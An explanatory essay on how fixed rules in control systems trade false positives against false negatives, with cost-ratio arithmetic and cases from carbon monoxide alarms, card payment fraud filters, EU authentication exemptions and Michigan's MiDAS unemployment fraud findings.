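# Value tradeoffs hidden in rule-based control systems: payment fraud filters, grid relays and railway interlocks

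## How a fixed rule weighs one harm against another

A rule-based control system is a device or program that compares a measurement with a condition fixed in advance and acts without human approval when the condition holds. Such systems refuse card payments that look like fraud, disconnect power lines that seem to have a fault, and hold a railway signal at red while another train is on the track ahead. The people who chose the condition are usually absent when it takes effect, and they may have chosen it decades earlier. The number or condition that determines when the system acts is its setting.

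In a household carbon monoxide alarm, the input is the concentration of the gas in the air, in parts per million (ppm), and the action is a siren. The condition, set by the American safety standard UL 2034, combines concentration with time. An alarm must sound after 60 to 240 minutes at 70 ppm, 10 to 50 minutes at 150 ppm, and 4 to 15 minutes at 400 ppm, according to *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Conformance Testing to UL 2034* (Brookman, 2014), a test report for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission.

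A carbon monoxide alarm can go wrong in two ways. It can sound when nobody is in danger (a needless action) or stay silent while a boiler poisons the house (a missed action). Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives. Engineers who design protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty power lines, call avoiding needless action "security" and avoiding missed action "dependability". A better sensor can reduce both errors, but with a given sensor, a more sensitive setting reduces missed actions and increases needless ones. Anyone who chooses the setting therefore decides how much of one harm to accept in order to reduce the other, whether or not they think of it that way.

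### Where the tradeoff sits

The most familiar way a fixed rule weighs one harm against another is through a threshold, a level that a measurement must reach before the rule acts. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how a team at Facebook examined the company's automated decisions, gives the example of a spam filter. Removing a genuine post mostly hurts the person who wrote it, while leaving spam in place hurts the people who read it. If a platform regards a wrongly removed post as ten times as bad as a missed piece of spam, the filter should remove a post only when the chance that it is spam is at least 91%.

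Carbon monoxide alarms rely on a time delay, which also trades one harm against another. UL Standards & Engagement, the body responsible for the alarm standard, tells consumers that certified alarms do not sound for a brief exposure, such as from lighting a gas stove. UL first published the standard in 1992, revised it in 1995 over worries about the alarms' stability, and revised it again in 1998 after comments from the gas industry and others (UL, 2005). From October 1998, an alarm had to be shown to stay silent for an hour at 70 ppm and for 30 days at 30 ppm. This spares people false alarms, but a household with a real leak at 70 ppm breathes the gas for at least an hour before the alarm sounds. UL's short history lists who commented and what changed, but includes no estimate of either harm.

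The tradeoff can also lie in the state a system enters when it loses power or breaks. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), compares two kinds of electronic door lock. When the power goes out, a "fail safe" lock can be opened from the outside, while a "fail secure" lock stays locked from the outside. An unlocked door lets rescuers in quickly, but also intruders. NIH wants fail-secure locks on most doors, including those of biocontainment laboratories, as long as people inside can still get out, and reserves fail-safe locks for places where rescuers need quick entry. An office responsible for fire safety and another responsible for physical security both have a say. Railway engineers use "fail-safe" more broadly, for designs in which a broken part leaves the system in the state they judge less dangerous, which for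 a door would depend on what is behind it.

Lists of exemptions are easier to overlook. When a power grid runs short, its operators cut off blocks of customers to save the rest, but spare those on a list of critical loads. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) presentation *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) reports that most of the natural gas production and processing sites surveyed had no such protection during that month's freeze in Texas. The power cuts therefore contributed to the fall in output of gas, which power stations needed. FERC could not say by how much, because the weather was also knocking out power to the same sites. People ordered these cuts, so this was not strictly automatic control, but the list still worked as a fixed rule because it settled in advance who would lose power. RTO Insider's *FERC Finalizes Winter Reliability Standards from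 2021’s Uri* (2024) reports that in February 2024 FERC finalized mandatory standards meant to stop utilities from cutting off critical gas sites in cold weather.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold, and back

For a threshold on a probability, a few lines of arithmetic connect the setting to the harms. Count one needless action as one unit of harm and one missed action as *c* units. The number *c* is the cost ratio. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real in the case at hand. Acting is a mistake only if the danger is absent, so the expected harm of acting is 1 − *p*. Holding back is a mistake only if the danger is present, so the expected harm of holding back is *c* × *p*. Acting is better when *cp* is larger than 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

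*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the system should act when the probability of danger is above 50%. If a missed action is four times as bad as a mistaken one, it should act above 20%, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 1%. For the spam filter, a missed action is a tenth as bad (*c* = 0.1), which gives the 91%. The threshold does not depend on how common the danger is, although fewer cases reach it when the danger is rare.

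The formula treats correct decisions as free, which they seldom are. Chemotherapy is miserable even for the patients who need it. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, a philosophical paper about the algorithms that American judges consult before deciding whether to detain a defendant, gives the general version, with a separate value for each of the four possible outcomes: a correct action (TP), a needless action (FP), a correct restraint (TN) and a missed action (FN). The threshold is then

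(TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN).

TN − FP is the loss from acting when one should have held back, and TP − FN is the loss from holding back when one should have acted. If we set the first loss to 1 and call the second *c*, we get the simple formula again. So *c* is based on how much worse each mistake is than the right decision in the same case. The loss from a missed cancer, for example, is the harm of the untreated disease minus the hardship of the treatment the patient was spared.

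The arithmetic also runs backwards. Given a system that already acts above some level of risk, one can ask which cost ratio would make that level the best choice. Solving for *c* gives

*c* = (1 − *p*) / *p*,

where *p* is the share of real cases among those that only just meet the setting. The result is the implied cost ratio. Medical statisticians have reasoned this way for years. A man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not below that, regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, in the example that *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) uses. The same conversion appears in *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (2026), which reports what would happen to heart patients at thresholds between 5% and 30%. Those correspond to ratios from 19 down to about 2.3.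 Researchers have also begun to estimate cost ratios for large language models from the choices the models make.

### A worked example

Bakalar and colleagues illustrate both directions with an imaginary doctor deciding which patients should receive chemotherapy. The doctor can sort patients into four risk groups but cannot tell who within a group has cancer. After consulting experts and the people affected, the doctor chooses a cost ratio of 4. The costs for 34 women are as follows.

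| Chance of cancer | Women in the group | Women with cancer | Cost of treating the group | Cost of not treating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 in 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 in 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Treating a group adds one unit of harm for each healthy woman in it, and leaving it untreated adds four units for each woman with cancer. Treating only the two groups at highest risk gives the lowest total, 19. Also treating the 1-in-6 group raises the total to 20, leaving the 1-in-4 group untreated raises it to 21, and treating nobody raises it to 36. These totals agree with the formula, which gives a threshold of 20% for a ratio of 4.

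The example continues with 32 men, of whom 22% have this cancer, compared with 26% of the women. More of the men fall into the low-risk groups. The best rule for them is still to treat anyone whose risk is above 20%, because the ratio between the two harms has not changed.

Suppose a hospital treats women in the top two groups and men in the top three, and nobody knows why. The women who only just qualify have a 1-in-4 chance of cancer, so the implied ratio for women is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The men who only just qualify have a 1-in-6 chance, which gives 5. The hospital therefore appears to regard a missed cancer as worse in a man than in a woman. Bakalar and colleagues accept that someone might believe this on reflection, but if nobody does, the hospital has found an error to correct.

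With groups this coarse, the single figures 3 and 5 are more exact than the evidence allows. Treating women at 1 in 4 implies a ratio of at least 3, and declining to treat them at 1 in 6 implies a ratio of at most 5. The ratio for men likewise lies between 5 and 9. The two ranges overlap only at 5, so unequal treatment is still a reasonable suspicion, but an honest report would give the ranges. The doctor in the original example had an actual ratio of 4, but anyone who looked only at the last group the doctor treated would have put it at 3.

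### Cases at the margin and cases on average

The implied ratio comes from the share of real cases among those who only just qualified for action. Of the eight women who only just qualified for treatment, two have cancer, or 25%, which gives a ratio of 3. The share of real cases among everyone the system acted on is much easier to get, but it gives the wrong ratio. Of all 18 women treated, seven have cancer, or 39%. Putting 39% into the formula gives a ratio of about 1.6.

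The two shares differ because the larger group includes patients about whom there was little doubt. If ten women who certainly have cancer are added to the example, the doctor treats them, and the rule for everyone else stays the same. But the share of real cases among the treated rises to 61%, and the formula returns 0.65, as if the doctor thought needless chemotherapy worse than a missed cancer. Only the borderline cases show how the doctor weighs the two harms, because a slightly different setting would change the decision only for them.

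The average still gives a bound. As long as real danger becomes more common as the measured risk rises, the share of real cases is smaller at the margin than among all the cases the system acts on, so the ratio computed from the average is a floor. If nine in ten of a system's alarms are false, its implied ratio is at least 9 and may be far higher. The cases the system let pass give a ceiling in the same way. Two of the 16 untreated women have cancer, which caps the ratio at 7. An outsider could therefore place the doctor's ratio between 1.6 and 7 from averages alone.

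Bakalar and colleagues raise a related problem with error rates in the removal of bullying posts. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that a system removes, and most harmless posts are ones like "Happy birthday!" that no system would remove. So a group of users who write many birthday greetings will have a low false positive rate, however harshly the system treats their borderline posts. Bakalar and colleagues prefer to estimate the share of posts at the removal threshold that really break the rules. Few posts score exactly at the threshold, and a simple average over nearby scores comes out too low because lower-scoring posts are more numerous, so they fit a weighted line through the posts around the threshold and take its value there. Human reviewers' scores aren't recorded, so the method for reviewers uses a model from psychology to infer a reviewer's threshold from the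 two error rates and the share of posts that break the rules. The model assumes that the evidence for good and bad posts follows two bell curves of equal width, and the estimate is wrong if it doesn't.

### Whether a setting expresses a value

An implied cost ratio is the ratio that would make a setting the best choice, whether or not anyone weighed the harms that way. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that many real systems arrive at their decisions through "heuristics, inertia" and possibly mistakes.

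Habit is probably the most common of these. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* (2026), a study of a test for antibiotic-resistant bacteria, uses a threshold of 50% as a "neutral" reference point and states that this is not a recommendation to doctors. The paper also notes that 50% weights the two kinds of error equally. A laboratory that adopted 50% for routine use because it was a convenient round number would be applying that weighting without having considered it.

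A mistaken belief about risk can produce the same effect. A doctor who holds a ratio of 4, but wrongly believes that men in the 1-in-6 group have a 1-in-4 chance of cancer, will treat them. The formula then returns 5 instead of 4 because the doctor misjudged the risk. Someone reading the treatment records could not tell this doctor from one who thinks missed cancers are worse in men.

Physical limits matter as well. When Brookman exposed alarms to 70 ppm of carbon monoxide, 48 units of four models sounded after 69 to 159 minutes, all within the standard. The sensors vary that much, and the standard allows it. A family with the slowest alarm would therefore breathe the gas for an hour and a half longer than one with the fastest, though presumably no one decided that they should.

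These points show that we can't infer a designer's intentions from a setting alone, but the implied ratio still describes what people bear. If the hospital in the example treats the twelve men in the 1-in-6 group, ten go through chemotherapy for nothing and two get treatment they need. That is five needless treatments for every cancer caught, whether the hospital weighed the matter carefully, copied its rule from a textbook or misread a table. Using the ratio as evidence of intention requires other support, such as minutes, memos or a record of alternatives that the designers rejected. Blame is a separate question, which depends on what the designers could have known and changed.

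The appeal to physical limits is also weaker than it looks. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, guidance written for US national security agencies, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) point out that spending more on data and modelling changes how often a system fails. How much to spend is therefore a value judgement, as is the choice of threshold. They advise agencies to decide deliberately which rates of false positives and false negatives are acceptable, and to write them down.

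The ratio also depends on whose harm is counted. In the cancer example both errors fall on the patient, which makes the weighing unusually simple. In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) separate a decision's value to the organization that makes it from its value to the people it affects, and argue that technical details often hide the balance between them. One of their examples is a bank that lends to everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 80%. This threshold implies that one default is as bad as refusing four people who would have repaid. That ratio may fairly reflect the bank's profits, but it leaves out what a refusal does to the applicant, who would very likely choose a different ratio.

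In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought that scientists who refuse to look at such judgements still make them, but haphazardly. He cited a statistics textbook on the usual significance levels (the cut-offs at which researchers call a result established), which had become standard without strict theoretical justification.

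Rudner considered the objection that a scientist could report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do about it. He answered that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Not everyone will find this convincing, since a person can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a statement about it. The dispute hardly matters for automatic control, because a relay must either open the breaker or leave it closed. Two engineers who have identical data but disagree about the harms have good reason to set the relay differently.

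Not everyone agrees that a ratio of costs is the right way to think about every such choice. Long's subject, detention before trial, is a hard case. Needlessly jailing someone harms that person and arguably also violates a right, and many philosophers deny that rights violations should be minimized by trading them against other harms. Long notes that anyone who assigns a number to each outcome anyway still needs a moral theory to determine the numbers. A person who believes that the state may never jail someone who would have done no harm cannot express this as a large cost, because no prediction is certain and any finite cost leaves some level of risk at which detention goes ahead. Such a person would have to hold that the practice should stop. Long leaves the question open, but adds that anyone who does detain people based on a score has to choose a cutoff, and that this choice reflects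 how bad they consider each of the two errors.

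## Card payment rules: blocked customers against fraud losses

When someone pays by card in an online shop, the shop and the bank that issued the card each check the payment against their own rules, usually within a second or two. Either can refuse it, and the card network that connects them can add a warning. A refusal prevents a loss if the payer is a thief, but if the payer is the cardholder, it needlessly blocks a customer, which the payments industry calls a false decline.

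### From checkout to approval

Suppose a woman in Madrid uses a new laptop to buy running shoes for €180 from a web shop in Lisbon. The shop, or the company that handles its payments, applies the first rules. PayPal's fraud tool, for example, uses statistical models and "velocity" rules, which react to the speed of spending. It blocks high-risk payments and sends suspicious ones to a person for review, according to *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025), which repeats companies' accounts of their own products. The card network may then add a score. Mastercard's score combines past payments with current behaviour and other risk data, and both shops and banks can act on it.

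The issuing bank usually scores a payment with a statistical model and then applies written rules. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing such rules, describes three outcomes: accept, decline, or alert. A rule may look at the score, at facts such as the amount, or at both. One payment can match several rules that call for different outcomes, so each rule has a priority. Staff can switch rules on and off at any time. Alerts go to fraud specialists, who may contact the account owner. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) adds that some rules are meant to protect the bank's business, not to catch fraud.

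FICO's *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* gives a typical rule based on the company's Falcon software, which scores card payments: "If Falcon score > 950, block card". Other rules are older than the models. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the fraud systems of the late 1990s relied on experts' rules about simple facts, such as whether the amount was above a limit or the purchase was in another country. The limits in these examples are illustrative.

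| Rule | The fraud it should stop | A good payment it also stops |
|---|---|---|
| More than five purchases in an hour | A thief spending before the owner cancels the card | Christmas shopping |
| First purchase in a new country | A stolen card number used abroad | A hotel bill on holiday |
| Online purchase above €500 | A large loss in one payment | A new washing machine |
| Purchase from a gift card seller | Goods that a thief can easily resell | A birthday present |

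Ali and Groß (2020), in *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, tested how much such facts matter. They made card payments at two websites and varied the region, the amount and the data identifying the computer. In the card's home region, under 5% of ordinary payments failed, but 40% failed when one other factor changed. Outside that region, about 60% failed, and also changing the computer data or the amount made refusal nearly certain. The researchers made the payments themselves, so presumably none of these refusals stopped a thief. But they were deliberately imitating suspicious customers, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary customers have a payment refused.

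### The false-positive ratio

Fraud managers often judge a rule by its false-positive ratio, the number of good payments it stops for each fraud it stops. (The false-positive *rate* is the share of all good payments that the rule stops.) At a ratio of five, one in six blocked payments is a fraud, so the rule is worth using only if a missed fraud costs at least five times as much as a false block. This matches the threshold formula, in which a cost ratio of five means blocking a payment when its chance of fraud is above one in six.

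To judge a rule that can only be on or off, a bank should use the ratio across everything the rule stops. To decide whether to lower an amount limit from €500 to €400, it needs the ratio among payments between those two amounts, which is usually worse. In both cases, it should count only the frauds that no other rule would have stopped. In CUInsight's *The same (fraud) rules do not apply to everyone*, a consultant claims to have cut one card issuer's rules from 46 to 12 while catching 10% more fraud by value and letting through 26% more spending. If that is right, many of the old rules were blocking good customers for little or no benefit.

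The answer also depends on whose costs one counts. Suppose that the six payments are for €100 each. Wedge and colleagues assume that the bank earns a fee of 1.75% on a sale and that half of the wrongly blocked payments succeed on a second try. A false block then costs the bank €0.88 on average, while a missed fraud costs it the full €100 if it refunds the customer. Suppose also that the shop makes a profit of €20 on each sale and permanently loses half of the sales that the rule wrongly blocks, and that the customer values the annoyance of a false block at €10 and the trouble of sorting out a fraud at €20.

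| Whose costs | A false block | A missed fraud | Most good payments the rule may stop per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, if it bears the fraud loss | €0.88 | €100 | 114 |
| Shop, if the bank bears the loss | €10 | a gain of €20 | none |
| Shop, if it bears the loss itself | €10 | €80 | 8 |
| Customer, with a refund | €10 | €20 | 2 |
| Customer, without a refund | €10 | €120 | 12 |

A bank that refunds its customers therefore gains a lot from a rule that stops five good payments per fraud, while its customers are worse off. A shop that bears no fraud losses would rather have no rule at all, because it profits even from sales to thieves.

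A missed fraud costs the three parties €100 in total (€80 in goods and €20 for the customer's trouble), while five false blocks cost them about €104, so the rule costs slightly more than it saves. The figures for the shop and the customer are invented, and slightly smaller ones would reverse the result. The law on who bears the fraud loss doesn't change the total, but it changes who has a reason to want a strict rule.

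Wedge and colleagues, a team from MIT and the Spanish bank BBVA, used real figures for the bank's costs in a test of 1.85 million card payments. With the threshold set to catch about 89% of frauds, the bank's existing scoring system flagged about 7.6 good payments for each fraud it caught. The 289,124 false alarms would have cost the bank €319,422, or €1.10 each, and the 4,741 missed frauds would have cost it €125,138, or about €26 each. Because a missed fraud cost the bank about 24 times as much as a false block, blocking 7.6 good payments to stop one fraud would still have saved it money. All the cards in the test had suffered fraud at some point. Fraud is much rarer among the bank's customers as a whole, so the same setting would flag more good payments per fraud.

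The team's new model cut false alarms to 53,592 at about the same detection rate, but it missed some large frauds, and the bank's total cost rose from €444,560 to €678,283. So the team multiplied each payment's estimated chance of fraud by its amount and set a new threshold. The total cost fell to €255,066, but false alarms rose to 133,254. The second setting stopped about 80,000 more good payments to save the bank about €567,000 in fraud. Based on the fees, those payments were worth around €16.5 million. If shops lost more than about 2.6% of that sum in profit, the change cost the bank and the shops together more than it saved. Wedge and colleagues discuss shops' losses and the risk of driving customers away, but they include neither in the total they used to compare the systems.

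### How many good payments fail

Nobody has a reliable count of false declines, which are genuine payments blocked as suspected fraud. Card issuers usually learn of a missed fraud when the cardholder sees the statement and complains, but a blocked payment leaves no charge to dispute, so nobody learns whether it was genuine unless someone asks.

The most quoted figures come from Javelin Strategy & Research, a US research company. *Overcoming False Positives* (Marchini and Van Dyke, 2015) reports that 15% of cardholders had a payment declined over suspected fraud in the past year, and that the declined payments came to $118 billion. Riskified, which sells fraud screening to online shops, gives the same 15% in *How Consumers Respond To False Declines* and says it commissioned a Javelin paper based on a survey of 3,200 consumers about their experiences in 2014. Riskified also cites a 2015 industry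 survey in which 65% of merchants thought that fewer than 5% of the orders they rejected as fraud were good. In Riskified's own data, 66% of such orders were good. Merchants had little way of knowing the true share, and Riskified had a commercial interest in reporting a high one.

A later Javelin report, *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018), found that far fewer people were affected, 6.7% of US consumers in 2017, based mainly on online panels of 5,000 and 3,000 people. The drop could reflect better screening or a difference in how the surveys counted. *False Dichotomy* (Davie, 2020), an article by an executive at the payments company Fiserv, still repeats the older figure that one in six cardholders has experienced a false decline. It adds a projection by the consultancy Aite Group that losses would reach $443 billion by 2021, nearly four times Javelin's total.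 PYMNTS and the payments company Nuvei report that 11% of US firms' online payments fail, but this includes failures of every kind, not just suspected fraud.

The $118 billion overstates what shops lose to declined payments, because it is the full price of everything that people tried to buy. Many of them bought it with another card, according to American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines*. If a third of the sales were lost for good and shops made 20% on them, shops would lose under $8 billion. That would be about as much as the roughly $9 billion lost to actual card fraud. Articles often compare that $9 billion with the full $118 billion, which is thirteen times as large, and conclude that blocking payments costs far more than fraud does.

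The evidence on what customers do after a decline has similar weaknesses. Wedge and colleagues cite 2015 figures from Javelin, in which 26% of shoppers whose cards were declined said they bought less from that merchant afterwards and 32% said they stopped buying there. Fiserv's evidence is better because it comes from the records of 20 million US debit cardholders. Fiserv found that 20% of cardholders stopped using a card after more than one false decline within six months, and that average monthly spending per card fell by 15%.

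Part of that fall might have happened anyway. American Banker reports that cards with two or more false declines had started with average spending of $2,100 a month, against about $850 for cards with none. Someone furnishing a house or travelling spends much more than usual, triggers more rules, and then goes back to normal spending. Fiserv would need to compare these cards with equally busy cards that had no declines. Its figures are probably an upper estimate of the harm to the bank, and they don't include a customer's embarrassment at the till.

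### Who chooses, and who pays

Banks and shops write their own rules, and some include exceptions for valuable customers. FICO found that the highest-spending 20% of accounts made up about 75% of the value of wrongly declined payments, roughly in proportion to their 70% share of all spending. FICO nevertheless proposes that banks stop blocking high spenders' payments when the fraud score is below 100, and estimates that this would bring in about $1.8 million a year in extra revenue for a representative group of cards. Only the bank's other rules would have blocked a payment with so low a score. Under the proposal, those rules could still block an equally safe payment from a customer who spends little. The exception therefore values a customer's inconvenience by the income the customer brings in. It can also backfire, because criminals target the wealthy people on banks' "no-decline" lists,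 as CUInsight's columnist warns.

The law and the card networks' contracts determine who bears the loss when a fraud gets through. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026), a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, shows how debit card fraud losses in the United States fall on issuing banks, merchants and cardholders. Networks such as Visa and Mastercard carry about 95% of remote debit payments by value. Between 2021 and 2023, merchants' losses on those networks' remote payments rose by 1.1 basis points (hundredths of a percent) and cardholders' losses rose by 0.3. The issuing banks make the final decision to approve a payment, but their losses fell by 0.1.

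Scams complicate the tradeoff because the deceived customer authorizes the payment. In Ireland, customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million that payment providers recorded in fraud losses of all kinds in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). The UK has moved much of this cost to the banks. Since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, initially up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The rule doesn't cover card payments, but it shows how liability affects how strictly a bank filters payments. A bank that owes nothing for a £1,000 scam loses little by letting it through, while one that owes £500 has a reason to stop many more transfers, including some that its customers meant to make.

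### The EU's fraud-rate thresholds

EU law also affects the tradeoff directly by setting when a bank must ask for extra proof of identity. "Strong customer authentication" requires at least two independent proofs, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. It stops thieves, but some genuine customers give up or mistype the code. A payment provider may therefore skip it for remote payments that look low-risk, up to an amount that depends on its own fraud record. The middle columns below show the limits that the EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2017), set out in June 2017. The last column is the product of the first two.

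| Largest payment without extra proof | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for transfers | Fraud expected per card payment of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €0.05 |

The last column is a rough guide, because a provider's overall fraud rate may not apply to its largest payments. Still, a regulator who cared only about the average loss per payment would have allowed a rate of nearly 0.03% at €500. The actual limit is about a third of that, so the limits give more weight to one large loss than to several small ones with the same total. Hayashi puts the European Economic Area's fraud rate for remote card payments at 0.103% in 2023. An average provider would therefore qualify for €100 but not for €250, and would have to cut its fraud rate by about 90% to reach €500.

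To use the exemption, a provider must have a low fraud rate and must also analyse each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as abnormal spending. The UK has kept this real-time check in its own version of the rule, in the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the relevant chapter of the regulation, defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments of a given type divided by the value of all remote payments of that type over a rolling 90 days. Money that the provider later recovers still counts as fraud. An audit must confirm that the calculation is complete and accurate, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires providers that use the exemptions to record the value of fraud at least every quarter.

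Blocking good payments hardly affects this calculation. A provider with €100 million in remote card payments and €65,000 in fraud has a rate of 0.065%, just above the limit for €250. If it adds a rule that stops €10,000 of fraud and €50,000 of good payments, its rate falls to 0.055% and it qualifies. If the rule stops €1 million of good payments instead, the rate is 0.056% and the provider still qualifies. The provider has some reason to be careful because it loses fees on blocked payments, but it has almost none under the legal test. Customers whose payments go through do benefit, because they get fewer requests for codes.

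### What the new EU regulation changes

The EU is close to replacing the law behind these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the member states' governments adopted their position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

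The compromise text from the Council of the EU leaves the exemptions to standards that the EBA must draft within a year of the regulation's entry into force, and contains no new table of fraud rates. The current limits may therefore survive or change. When drafting the standards, the EBA must balance the risk of fraud against the consumer's experience, especially for small payments.

The larger change is that a bank with "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud must suspend the payment. If it lets the payment through anyway, the customer bears none of the loss unless the customer acted fraudulently, and the bank has to prove that it followed the rule. Banks must also, under certain conditions, refund customers deceived by fraudsters posing as the bank. Both provisions make missed fraud more expensive for banks and so encourage them to set their filters to block more payments.

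Several other provisions protect customers against wrongly refused payments. A bank may not refuse an authorized payment that meets the terms of its contract with the customer unless the law provides otherwise, and a payment is not suspicious merely because it is unusual. When the bank refuses a payment, it must normally tell the customer the specific reasons and how to have the decision corrected, and it may not charge for a refusal over suspected fraud. These protections are weaker than those against missed fraud, because the bank does not automatically have to pay the customer when it wrongly refuses a payment. Under the rules on liability for failed payments, a refused order is treated as never received. A customer who misses a deadline because of a wrongful refusal can complain, or may have a claim under national contract law, but has to pursue it.

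The reporting duties are similarly one-sided. At least once a year, providers must give their national authorities statistics on fraud, including how many victims received a refund, how many did not, and why. The EBA and the European Central Bank must publish the combined figures. The text includes nothing about counting good payments that a bank stopped. Other regulators may require such a count, but none of the estimates of false declines above uses one.

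The new rules would make needless actions easier to count. After suspending a payment, a bank must normally contact the customer and then decide whether to carry the payment out. Each payment suspended and later released is probably a needless action, and the bank will have a record of it. Instant transfers would be harder to include because the bank has no duty to contact the customer before deciding on them. The EBA has a year from the regulation's entry into force to specify the fraud statistics that banks must supply, and it could propose including these cases.

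## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for people who had claimed unemployment benefits dishonestly. MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud, impose a fine of up to four times the sum in dispute and have the person's tax refund seized, whereas a customer whose bank refuses a payment can often try another card.

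In this system, a needless action is a finding of fraud against someone who committed none, and a missed action is a fraud the agency never pursues. Many cases fall between the two, such as when someone misreads a form and is overpaid. The agency can ask for that money back, but Michigan law allows a fraud finding and a fine only when someone intentionally misled the agency.

### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

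MiDAS could not determine whether a claimant had intended to deceive, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five former claimants. It checked for mismatches between the benefits a person had drawn and the wages that employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to list wages by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the quarterly total equally among the 13 weeks.

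Suppose a man is out of work for the first eight weeks of a quarter and draws $362 a week in benefits. He then finds a job and earns $6,500 in the remaining five weeks. He has done nothing wrong, but averaging his wages over the whole quarter gives $500 a week, so he appears to have worked during the eight weeks he drew benefits and hidden it.

The agency told Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. The identical amounts suggest that the figure was an average, but she later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

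After finding a mismatch, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and then why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. Three of the eight, including "I needed the money", led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant had denied giving false information on purpose.

Claimants had 14 days to reply by post, or 10 if they had chosen electronic messages. MiDAS recorded anyone who missed the deadline as having knowingly deceived the agency, but people could miss it for many innocent reasons. The system searched up to six years of old claims, so it wrote to people who had long since stopped drawing benefits. Its emails told them to check their online accounts but didn't mention fraud, and it kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier post had been returned undelivered.

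An unreturned questionnaire is evidence of fraud only if dishonest claimants are more likely than honest ones to ignore it. If 75% of dishonest claimants and 60% of honest ones failed to reply (invented figures), a missing reply would raise the probability of fraud from 20% to about 24%. MiDAS treated a missing reply as proof, and the US Department of Labor found that most of the intentional fraud findings it examined were based on an unreturned questionnaire.

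Agency employees could do most of these steps themselves, but they used the same decision rules. So an employee who recorded that no reply had arrived reached the same result as the computer.

### What the claimant then owed

After a fraud finding, MiDAS issued two notices and a bill. For a first finding, the penalty was double an overpayment under $500 and four times an overpayment of $500 or more, with interest of 1% a month. The man in the example would owe $2,896 in benefits and $11,584 in penalties. He would have 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS would send him a demand for payment and, if he did not pay, send the federal and state tax authorities a request to divert his refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency would take money from his wages.

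An appeal did not always stop collection. Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency still intercepted his tax refund in June 2015, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). That September the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and declared its findings void, and it later returned the money.

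### What the reviews found

The agency's own staff re-examined the findings in stages. They first reviewed 22,427 cases and decided that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The 93% became the most quoted figure, but it covers only this first batch. The completed review covered 62,784 unappealed findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The first three columns below show its results, taken from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

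| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Reversed for each one upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | 5.7 |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 0.8 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 2.4 |

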